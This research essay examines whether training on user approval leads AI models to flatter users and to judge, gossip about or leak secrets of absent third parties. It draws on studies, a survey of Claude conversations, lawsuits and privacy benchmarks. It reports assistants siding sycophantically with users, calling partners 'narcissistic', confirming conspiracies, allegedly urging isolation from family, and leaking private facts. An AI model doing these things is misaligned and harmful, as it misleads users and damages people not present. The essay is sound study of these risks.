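Llama-3-8B-Instruct is very small by current standards. The researchers repeated the training on three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased there too. Current assistants are far larger, and it isn't obvious whether that makes such behaviour more or less likely. A more capable model might be harder to push into absurd advice, but it would also be better at working out what each user wants to hear.

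The simulated users are a more serious limitation. The researchers told the simulator which users would reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. Some of the settings were also artificial, with a booking tool that always failed and risky actions that always turned out pleasantly. Williams and colleagues answer that their argument requires only 2% of users to give this kind of feedback. That is a fair reply for validation in general, but nobody has shown that even 2% of users would reward gossip from an assistant, and the experiments on robots and chatbots don't settle the question.

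The researchers also tried training over longer conversations, but runs of up to ten turns were unstable and produced no more harm than runs of one or two. This kind of training would have more difficulty producing a habit that is rewarded only later, such as telling Maya half a secret on Monday so that she returns on Tuesday.

### From the rewarded conversations to all the others

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a rewarded habit spreading through a deployed assistant. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. For a rare word, that corresponds to a k of about 1. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher under this reward.

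The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy replies, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy instructions as in replies with them. The company also found many of them in the examples it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Some of these examples came from earlier models, which would have passed the habit on.

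OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to discourage the mentions. A habit of hinting that the user's colleagues are unreliable could spread in the same way, and could be much harder to notice than a word that a company can count.

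The goblins spread to everyone, while the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues gave its worst replies to only 2% of users, probably because the other 98% rated such replies poorly and the chatbot could tell the two groups apart. Nothing similar limited the goblins. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, the validation-seekers were hard to identify, and the habit also spread to other users. Gossip could follow either pattern. If some users dislike it and the assistant remembers who they are, it may gossip only with those who enjoy it. A small group of enthusiasts could make gossip common for everybody if most users neither reward nor punish it.

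### Training for warmth

A habit may also spread without being rewarded, because it tends to accompany something the developer wants. Warmth is an obvious candidate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people to make them warmer, while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a training set of 1,617 conversations.

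The warm models' error rates were higher than the originals' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, well below the "10 to 30" in the paper's abstract. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

The gap between warm and original models also varied with the user's mood. It was 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness. Anger made no significant difference, so these results don't suggest that Maya would get a less accurate answer because she was furious with Daniel.

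Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth itself was responsible. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests at similar rates.

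The researchers had expected this result. People who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other, so a model trained on human writing may have learned the two habits together. By the same reasoning, making an assistant warmer could also make it more likely to take Maya's side against Daniel, as sympathetic friends often do. This is an inference, because all the test questions had factual answers and none asked for a judgment of someone the user knew. An experimenter could easily test it by giving the warm, cold and original models the same complaints about colleagues and comparing what each model writes about those colleagues.

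In a follow-up, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) disagree about refusals, reporting that warmth training does make models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. They suspected that the training conversations were at fault rather than warmth, so they rewrote the users to be disagreeable and paired them with warm but calming replies. This is a promising idea for someone like Maya, because a model trained this way would see examples of being kind to an angry person without feeding the anger.

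### Training to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to be popular with an audience rather than with one user. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

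The trained models became slightly more popular. With the second method, the audience preferred their messages to the original model's in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and task. GPT-4o then checked the messages for various faults:

| Share of messages with the fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
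| Elections: populism | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. The exception was Llama's rate of social media disinformation, which fell by 29% even though Llama's posts became more popular. The abstract highlights the 188.6% rise in Qwen's rate on the same task. Most of the other increases were only a percentage point or two.

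The election messages most resemble gossip. In one example, the original model calls a candidate a "defender of our Constitution" without naming an enemy. After training, the model says the candidate opposes "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The audience preferred a version with a common enemy, which fits the research on shared dislike. However, the target is a political movement rather than a private person, and politicians often attack their opponents in public.

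It is less clear that popularity caused the increases. When a model imitates whichever of two messages an audience prefers, selection can at most double a rare fault in one round, so selection alone should have raised Qwen's social media disinformation to at most about 3.3%. It reached 4.0% with the simpler method and 4.8% with the other. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading while barely gaining in popularity. Fine-tuning may have made the models more careless with facts regardless of which messages the audience chose. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would separate the two effects.

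El and Zou also tested one result on real people, who saw pairs of sales pitches from Llama and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Simulated audiences can therefore be a reasonable guide to what people prefer, at least for product descriptions. It is much less certain that they would be as good a guide to how Maya feels about a remark on Daniel, because she knows him and has to work with him the next day.

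## What deployed assistants say about people who are not present

The small chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval insulted a user's wife and staff. Commercial assistants get much more varied training, so they may not behave the same way. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's survey of real conversations with Claude. In thousands of them, Claude passed judgment on other people, usually someone in the user's own life, and nearly always because the user had asked it to.

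### A survey of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They wanted to know how often an assistant might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values; they weren't looking for gossip. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether the user was actually misled.

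To protect privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations instead of people:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. It kept 110,233.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment.
3. Opus also described what Claude and the user had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a model summarized each cluster. The summaries contain illustrative phrases, not exact quotations.

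In a check on 50 conversations, Opus chose the same severity level as a human rater 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a separate test, the first step lost about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. That step was also designed to remove users with malicious intent, so someone who used Claude to smear a former partner might not appear in the results.

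Claude severely distorted a user's beliefs, or risked doing so, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Milder cases were much more common, particularly on personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

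### Verdicts on partners and colleagues

Sharma and colleagues studied moral judgments in 7,883 conversations that Opus had rated moderate or severe, about one in 190 of the whole sample. Claude most often judged a person in the user's life, and it judged people's character more often than particular actions.

In one severe cluster, Claude called users' romantic partners "manipulative", "toxic" or "narcissistic" and gave instructions such as "block them". In another, it described spouses as "emotionally dead" and assured users that their affairs were justified. In a moderate cluster about the workplace, Claude called colleagues and supervisors "toxic", "narcissistic" and "vultures", and told users that they had read the situation correctly. Some users then resigned or refused to work with those people.

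Most of this is gossip, though some of the partners probably were abusive. Claude and the researchers had only the user's account, so the survey can't distinguish sound warnings from slander. The severity ratings don't help, because for moral judgments they mostly reflect how much the user relied on Claude's verdict, not whether it was fair.

The researchers also examined 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. In a typical cluster, users described glances, emoji and slow replies from someone they were attracted to. Claude told users that this person loved them, gave percentages for its predictions and wrote out what the person was supposedly thinking. In a more serious cluster, it agreed that relatives or colleagues were conspiring against the user, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING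 GUN".

Other people's thoughts may have come up so often partly because the researchers told Opus to count confident claims about someone's motives or hidden feelings as distortion. That seems reasonable, since Claude couldn't know such things.

Claude rarely made up facts outright. Most often it agreed with what the user already suspected, or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. So if Maya suspected that Daniel was undermining her, we should expect a similar assistant to confirm her suspicion rather than invent a new accusation.

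### What users rewarded and what the preference model rewarded

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment and across all topics.

This doesn't prove that users liked the verdicts. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so someone might have been pleased with a well-written message to an ex. The data also don't show how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. However, ratings were well below average when the conversation showed, often through the user's expressed regret, that a user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgment against their own values. The ratings don't capture regret that comes after a user has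 given a thumbs-up and closed the chat.

Such conversations also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who leave ratings may have changed.

The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's own training would reward this behaviour. They used a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, that had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. From groups of these replies of increasing size, they picked the one that the preference model scored highest. If the model favoured disempowering replies, their share of the picks should have risen as the groups grew,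 but it barely changed.

These two results suggest different values of k, the reward advantage in the formula for how training spreads a habit. The thumbs data are consistent with a positive k, which would make the habit more common. The preference model's k was close to zero, so training on it alone would neither spread the habit nor remove it. If a company added thumbs data to its reward, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o rollback, its assistant's verdicts could therefore become harsher, and a preference model like this one would do little to prevent that.

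That conclusion is an inference, since the 360 prompts covered disempowerment in general, not just judgments about third parties. The model that labelled the replies was also inconsistent, which could hide a small preference. An average near zero might also hide opposite tendencies on different prompts. Shapira and colleagues found this kind of variation when they tested reward models on users' factual mistakes.

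### Siding with the user in a conflict

The survey covered only one company's assistant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on three sets of text:

- On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher.
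- On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models cleared the poster 51% of the time.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as lying about when one had sent some documents, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

The study's headline finding is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to be an average of the three figures, in percentage points. It can't be an ordinary percentage increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design.

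The rates for the advice requests and the harmful actions also leave out replies that took no clear position. On the advice requests, the median model clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action in only 885 of 3,027 replies. So when assistants took a side, they sided with users far more often than people did, but most of the time they didn't explicitly take one.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed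 to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval. Trust was rated from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
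| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these effects were statistically significant. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Neither a warm style nor the belief that a person wrote the reply made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make up. People rated advice more highly when they thought it came from a person, but approval from a supposed AI changed their view of the conflict about as much.

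These experiments are strong evidence for part of the chain that leads from what users like to how assistants are trained, because the researchers assigned the replies at random. If Maya quarrels with Daniel and an assistant backs her, she will probably rate it higher and say she would use it again. It is less certain that she would return, since the participants only stated their intentions.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from people liking approval and how much came from their disliking criticism. An assistant that declined to judge Maya or Daniel might do almost as well as one that took her side. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as support, so a neutral condition would have been hard to create.

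### Agreement that leaves the other person out

An assistant can side with a user without gossiping. In the live chats reported in an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the approving version of GPT-4o mentioned people other than the user significantly less often than the disapproving version did. It raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages.

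Stanford Report's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives an example of an assistant excusing a user. The user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that the user's actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". The reply didn't criticize the girlfriend, though it also mentioned "material or financial contribution", which a suspicious reader could take as a hint that she cared about money.

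In the same way, an assistant can tell Maya that she has every right to be annoyed about the deadline without mentioning Daniel. Daniel may still lose out, because the assistant ignored his side and Maya is less likely to wonder what held him up. A test that counted only unkind remarks about him would miss this.

One limitation is that the researchers counted how often each version mentioned other people but did not assess whether the mentions were favourable. The disapproving version had to explain why the participant was in the wrong, which meant discussing the person who had been hurt. The approving version mentioned other people less often, but it could still have been harsher about them.

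Approval of the user and criticism of someone else may well affect trust in opposite ways, which is also a reason not to treat these experiments as evidence that users reward gossip. Participants thought more highly of the morals of an adviser that approved of them, but in the Yale robot experiment, people trusted the robot's morals less after it criticized the experimenter. The settings were very different, and an experimenter would need to vary approval and criticism separately to test this.

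The survey of Claude does show the two occurring together. Its clusters come from conversations that Opus had already flagged, many of them dozens or hundreds of messages long, whereas the live chats had only eight rounds. Approval may turn into criticism of the other person as a user keeps returning to the same grievance. The findings of Sharma and colleagues only partly support this. Distorted beliefs usually grew over the course of a conversation, but in most conversations about moral judgments, the severity stayed about the same.

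### Allegations in court

Several lawsuits allege that ChatGPT turned users against people close to them. The plaintiffs and their lawyers chose what to quote, and a court would still have to test their claims.

In April 2026, a woman suing anonymously alleged that her former boyfriend had used GPT-4o to stalk and humiliate her. According to the complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), he asked the chatbot to analyse their breakup, and it produced dozens of reports that imitated psychological assessments. One allegedly gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%, and another allegedly described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he allegedly sent such material to her friends, family, colleagues and clients.

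The complaint acknowledges that the woman has no direct access to the chat logs. It relies on sources including the reports he sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, and emails he copied her on. So it is unclear how much of the abuse GPT-4o added and how much he dictated. OpenAI had not publicly responded when the news broke, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*.

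Another case involves Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son, police said, killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (Fortune, 2025). Roth reports in *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT put a ‘target’ on murdered woman* that the chatbot allegedly suggested she was part of a surveillance campaign against him. If that is accurate, the case resembles the cluster in which Claude confirmed that relatives were plotting against a user.

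Most of the other cases concern isolation from family:

- The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from his loved ones, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI put continued engagement and session length ahead of his safety. OpenAI offered its "deepest sympathies" and said it was reviewing the filing, according to Fortune (2025).
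- Relatives of Amaurie Lacey, 17, and Zane Shamblin, 23, who also died by suicide, make similar claims about isolation, according to California Insider's *Suicides and Delusions*. Theirs were among seven lawsuits from November 2025. *ChatGPT told them they were special*, a news article about the seven, describes at least three in which the chatbot allegedly encouraged users to cut off loved ones. OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings, Fortune (2025) reported.
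- Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o isolated a man from relatives who were urging him to see a doctor, and convinced him that medical care was unnecessary.

In its first statements, OpenAI neither accepted nor disputed the claims about relatives. A California court is handling many of the lawsuits together, and plaintiffs are still filing more. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new ones that it expected would join the same proceeding.

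A user's isolation from his family is weak evidence that a chatbot gossiped about them, because it can draw him away by criticizing them or just by being easier to talk to. Lawyers bring the worst cases they can find, so the lawsuits can't show how often any of this happens. If the cases produce full chat logs, researchers could check whether the chatbot criticized relatives before the user did. They can't check this for individual users in the survey of Claude, which published only summaries.

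### What users asked for and what assistants volunteered

There is good evidence that assistants judge absent people when users ask them to. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues examined for moral judgments, nearly all users had asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong" or "is she a narcissist". The complaint about the breakup reports also describes a user who asked for judgments. It is unknown how often other companies' assistants do this. The survey's models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ.

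If Maya asks whether Daniel is a narcissist, an assistant can answer that a missed deadline is weak evidence about anyone's personality. But that answer may disappoint her, so training for engagement could teach the assistant to give a damning one instead.

There is much less evidence that assistants go further than users want. The best example is a moderate cluster about marriage, in which Claude agreed that users' spouses were abusive or manipulative. When users corrected details or expressed mixed feelings, Claude typically took this as a sign that they were minimizing the abuse. Claude was then judging the spouse more harshly than the user was, although people in abusive marriages can minimize the abuse, and a counsellor might say the same. It would be as if Maya mentioned that Daniel had been covering for a sick colleague, and the assistant replied that she was making excuses for him.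 The claims that ChatGPT urged users to cut off relatives would also be evidence of this, if the courts find them true.

None of the survey's clusters about partners, relatives or colleagues describes Claude revealing a real secret about someone or asking the user to keep one. The closest examples are the confident claims about what a love interest secretly felt. These sound like inside information, but Claude had no inside source, and users had usually asked for them.

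This absence is only weak evidence that assistants don't volunteer secrets, because neither study was designed to detect such disclosures. Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted beliefs, so if Claude had leaked a true fact about Daniel, Opus might have rated the conversation harmless. In the Reddit test, Cheng and colleagues let the models output only a verdict. In their live chats, GPT-4o had no information about the other person except what the participant had typed, so it had no secrets to reveal.

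## What assistants know about other people and how well they keep it private

An assistant can repeat Maya's complaints about Daniel, but it can't tell her anything true and new about him without another source. The personal agents that Meta and OpenAI launched in September 2026 have plenty, because they can read a user's mail and calendar.

### Where the material comes from

Information about Daniel can harm him in different ways depending on where the assistant got it. In a leak, the assistant reveals a true fact to someone Daniel was keeping it from. The assistant can also bring up a fact that isn't secret in the wrong setting, for example by mentioning his old bankruptcy, which is on public record, when Maya asks for help with a slide. In a fabrication, the assistant makes up the information.

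| Source | What the assistant might tell Maya | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Daniel once went bankrupt | A fact outside its setting, or a fabrication if that was another Daniel |
| What Maya has said in this chat | Her own complaint, reworded as the assistant's opinion | Nothing new to her, but a leak if the assistant also puts it in an email to a client |
| Stored memory | Daniel's marriage trouble, which she mentioned in spring, while she plans a team lunch | A fact outside its setting |
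| Connected mail and calendar | A recruiter's message to Daniel, buried in a thread that someone forwarded to her by mistake | A leak |
| Group chats and shared assistants | Something Daniel wrote in a channel she can't see | A leak |
| Invention | Daniel has been interviewing since March | A fabrication |

The people a model learns about in training are mainly those with a public record, such as Kevin Roose. It has probably learned nothing about someone like Daniel. If it gives a detail about his private life with no other source on him, the detail is almost certainly made up or about someone else with the same name.

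Users themselves supply a lot of information about other people, since they readily confide in a friendly chatbot and their problems usually involve someone else. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a journalist who gave a chatbot WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article. Some interviewees in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, however, protected other people's identities as well as their own when they talked to an AI partner.

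ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry information from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (2026) examines a common design in which software condenses earlier chats into notes and adds them to the system prompt of each new conversation. The model still sees Maya's remark about Daniel's marriage months later, whatever she is asking about. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that researchers usually assume a flat list of notes, so the model has to work out which ones are relevant.

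An assistant can also combine notes from different conversations to infer something nobody told it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such hidden privacy risks. Suppose Maya mentions one week that Daniel has started wearing a suit on Fridays, and the next week that he has asked her for a reference. An assistant could conclude that he is job-hunting. If it says so, it could reveal his secret or start a false rumour.

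An assistant that reads only Maya's mailbox can't leak much to her, because she could have opened every message herself, though it can still find a line about Daniel that she would never have noticed. Leaks are easier when one assistant serves several people and learns from one what another isn't supposed to know. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) calls this "cross-audience memory leakage" and proposes a boundary between audiences that doesn't depend on which model the assistant uses.

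### The personal agents of 2026

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, start with context from ChatGPT's memory and work with the apps a user connects (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*). On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to its Plus plan worldwide and promised that they would "find ways to help before you ask" (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that dots and Meta's agent, Muse, can both access emails, logins and calendar events.

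These agents also take the initiative. In the survey of Claude, nearly all the moral judgments were answers to a user's question. An agent that messages Maya first has more chances to bring up Daniel when she hasn't asked about him.

Muse keeps the most organized records on other people. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the agent's internal instructions and found that every hour it updates its files on the user and on people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails. The files cover how people met, their shared interests, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" within a social group. Many of these people have never used Muse. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a WIRED report that Meta instructs Muse to keep a "page for every person in the user’s life".

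Meta didn't dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson said Muse remembers what matters to users, including "information about others that you choose to share". This overstates how much choice is involved. If a colleague emails Maya about Daniel's divorce, neither the colleague nor Daniel has chosen to share it with Muse, and Maya's only choice was to connect her mailbox.

Meta also instructs Muse to "strengthen your relationship" with the user, partly by noticing inside jokes, and to learn which kinds of prompts work best on each person. Muse thus has both a record of the user's quarrels and instructions to build rapport. TIME doesn't report that Muse gossips or that Meta tells it to. The records also have ordinary uses, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations.

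Muse agents pass on lessons about what works, after removing names and other identifying details, and Meta uses these lessons to improve the product. If remarks about absent friends made users more responsive, Meta could end up spreading the habit of making them through these lessons, without rewarding it in training.

Meta gives control over this information to the user, not to the people in the files. Users can tell Muse to forget something and opt out of having their conversations used for training. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026) reports that they can also let Muse read from a service without writing to it, or limit its access to one task or period of time. Daniel has none of these controls, and even if Maya asks Muse to forget what she said about him, her original message may stay in the chat. Meta instructs Muse not to point that out. Meta also planned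 to offer an encrypted version by the end of 2026, which would hide Daniel's details from Meta but not from Maya.

Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine, so Daniel's agent shouldn't be able to pass his secrets to Maya's. This protection depends on sound engineering. Wilkins recounts a 404 Media report that, just before the launch, Meta rushed to fix a flaw that would have let users break into the database behind Muse.

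### One calendar entry, traced

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can be used to judge whether sharing a piece of information is appropriate in a given context. As *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains, the norms for sharing information depend on its sender, recipient and subject, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

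Suppose Daniel tells his manager that he has hospital appointments on Thursdays, so she can arrange cover. She writes "Daniel, hospital" in the team calendar. Maya's assistant reads the calendar while drafting her message about the deadline, and mentions the appointments to Maya.

| | First flow | Later flow |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Daniel | The assistant |
| Recipient | His manager | Maya |
| Subject | Daniel | Daniel |
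| Type of information | Health | Health |
| Condition of sharing | Only for arranging cover | None |

The information is true, and Maya could have opened the calendar herself, but neither fact makes the second flow appropriate. The manager arguably broke Daniel's condition first, when she wrote down the reason for his absence. The assistant then told Maya the reason, though she hadn't looked for it. It could have written "Daniel is away on Thursday, so ask for the draft by Wednesday". Colleagues normally share their availability, and that is all Maya needs to set a new date.

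The framework works best where norms are settled, and people have had little time to settle norms for agents that read mail. For example, people could disagree about whether Muse counts as a recipient when it adds Daniel's appointments to a page about him, even if it has not told anyone yet. It probably does, because the information has moved from a calendar for planning work to a profile of his life.

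*When Disability Disclosure Travels* describes a study in which Tran and colleagues asked 300 ChatGPT users to judge various flows of information. Safeguards such as anonymization affected their judgments more than the trustworthiness of the recipient did. Users may therefore accept Muse's anonymous lessons more readily than its pages about their friends. But the study surveyed users, and the friends described on those pages may see things differently.

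### How well models keep secrets

Researchers began testing language models on such cases in 2023, when *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, by Mireshghallah and colleagues, introduced a benchmark called ConfAIde. In some of its scenarios, a person confides in a friend, who later talks to someone who might benefit from knowing the secret, and the model has to judge whether the friend should reveal it. In others, the model summarizes a meeting for someone who mustn't find out about part of it, such as plans for their surprise party. GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately about 39% of the time, and ChatGPT, which then ran on an older model, did so 57% of the time. These models are long out of date, but the secret-keeping scenarios are unusually close to gossip because they concern what one person may say about another.

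A model can recognize that information is private and still reveal it. *PrivacyLens* (Shao et al., 2024) compared models' answers to questions about privacy with what the same models did as agents, such as writing a message using a person's files. The answers didn't reliably predict the behaviour. Even when told to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%.

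Hussain and colleagues extended this work to information that concerns several people at once, such as group photos, shared calendars and contact lists. They used a language model to write 97 short scenarios in which someone is about to share such information. They asked eight open models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, who was involved and whether sharing would be appropriate. Six models recognized more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to more than one person. Seven scored below 74% at identifying the other people whose information was at stake, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate.

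The high scores are less impressive than they look. The information always belonged to several people, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have got full marks. A model that objected to all sharing would also have looked perfect, because sharing was never appropriate. The eight models were already old when the study appeared, and none of them had to act. Still, an assistant that doesn't notice Daniel in a document can hardly protect him, and this is the only one of these tests designed around people in his position.

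Assistants with memory have more to reveal. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) gave models detailed profiles of invented users, along with tasks such as applying for a loan or emailing a landlord. A good reply uses only the facts the task requires. Violation rates reached 69% among leading models. GPT-5's rate was much lower on a single task, at 0.1%, but rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. A low rate per message can therefore add up to a substantial risk for someone who uses an assistant every day.

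*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay et al., 2025) planted secrets in a user's stored records and tested assistants that search those records. The assistants leaked secrets in up to 27% of interactions. An instruction to protect privacy cut this to about 5%, but the assistants still retrieved the sensitive records and relied on the model not to reveal them.

Newer models may well do better than GPT-5. A larger problem is that *CIMemories* mostly tests whether an assistant reveals the user's own information to outsiders, whereas a gossiping assistant would reveal an outsider's information to the user.

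### Mistakes and rewarded leaks

A model that leaks by mistake has usually failed to identify who should know what, or it includes a fact because the fact is in its prompt and looks useful. We should expect it to leak dull facts about as often as interesting ones. A model rewarded for leaking would favour the facts that users enjoy. Teaching that model to recognize secrets might even make the leaking worse, because an assistant can offer Daniel's job search to Maya as a confidence only if it recognizes that he is hiding it.

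Mistakes still matter because reinforcement learning can strengthen them. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's replies about colleagues reveal something they shouldn't, and that users like these replies enough to give them an advantage of k = 3. By the formula for how training spreads a habit, their share would rise to about 17%. If they started at 0.1%, it would rise to about 2%.

User feedback could make an assistant better at keeping its users' secrets but worse at keeping other people's. Maya will probably give a thumbs-down if she notices that the assistant put her medical history in an email to her landlord, and training on her ratings would then discourage such leaks. But if the assistant tells her about Daniel's hospital appointments, Daniel is the victim, and he doesn't get to rate the reply. We therefore can't infer the starting rate for gossip from benchmark leak rates.

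Training can also increase leaks without rewarding them. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it worse at judging what to share in a given context. For example, a model trained for helpfulness may bring up a user's inheritance dispute in a visa application. The model probably learns that using what it remembers is helpful and applies this too widely. A developer who wanted an attentive assistant could therefore produce more accidental leaks, and training on user approval could then reinforce the ones that users like.

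### What Daniel can do about it

In English and American law, defamation requires a false statement that harms someone's reputation, and telling one other person can be enough. If an assistant invented a claim that Daniel cheats on his expenses, he might have a case. He couldn't sue for defamation if the assistant leaked something true, and a court might treat "he's a narcissist" as an opinion. An insinuation can be defamatory if a reasonable reader would take it to assert something false, but defamation is harder to prove in that case.

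*Walters v. OpenAI* was discouraging for people in Daniel's position. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and soon found that the claim was false, so the court held that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages. Daniel would have a stronger case if Maya believed the assistant and he lost a promotion as a result.

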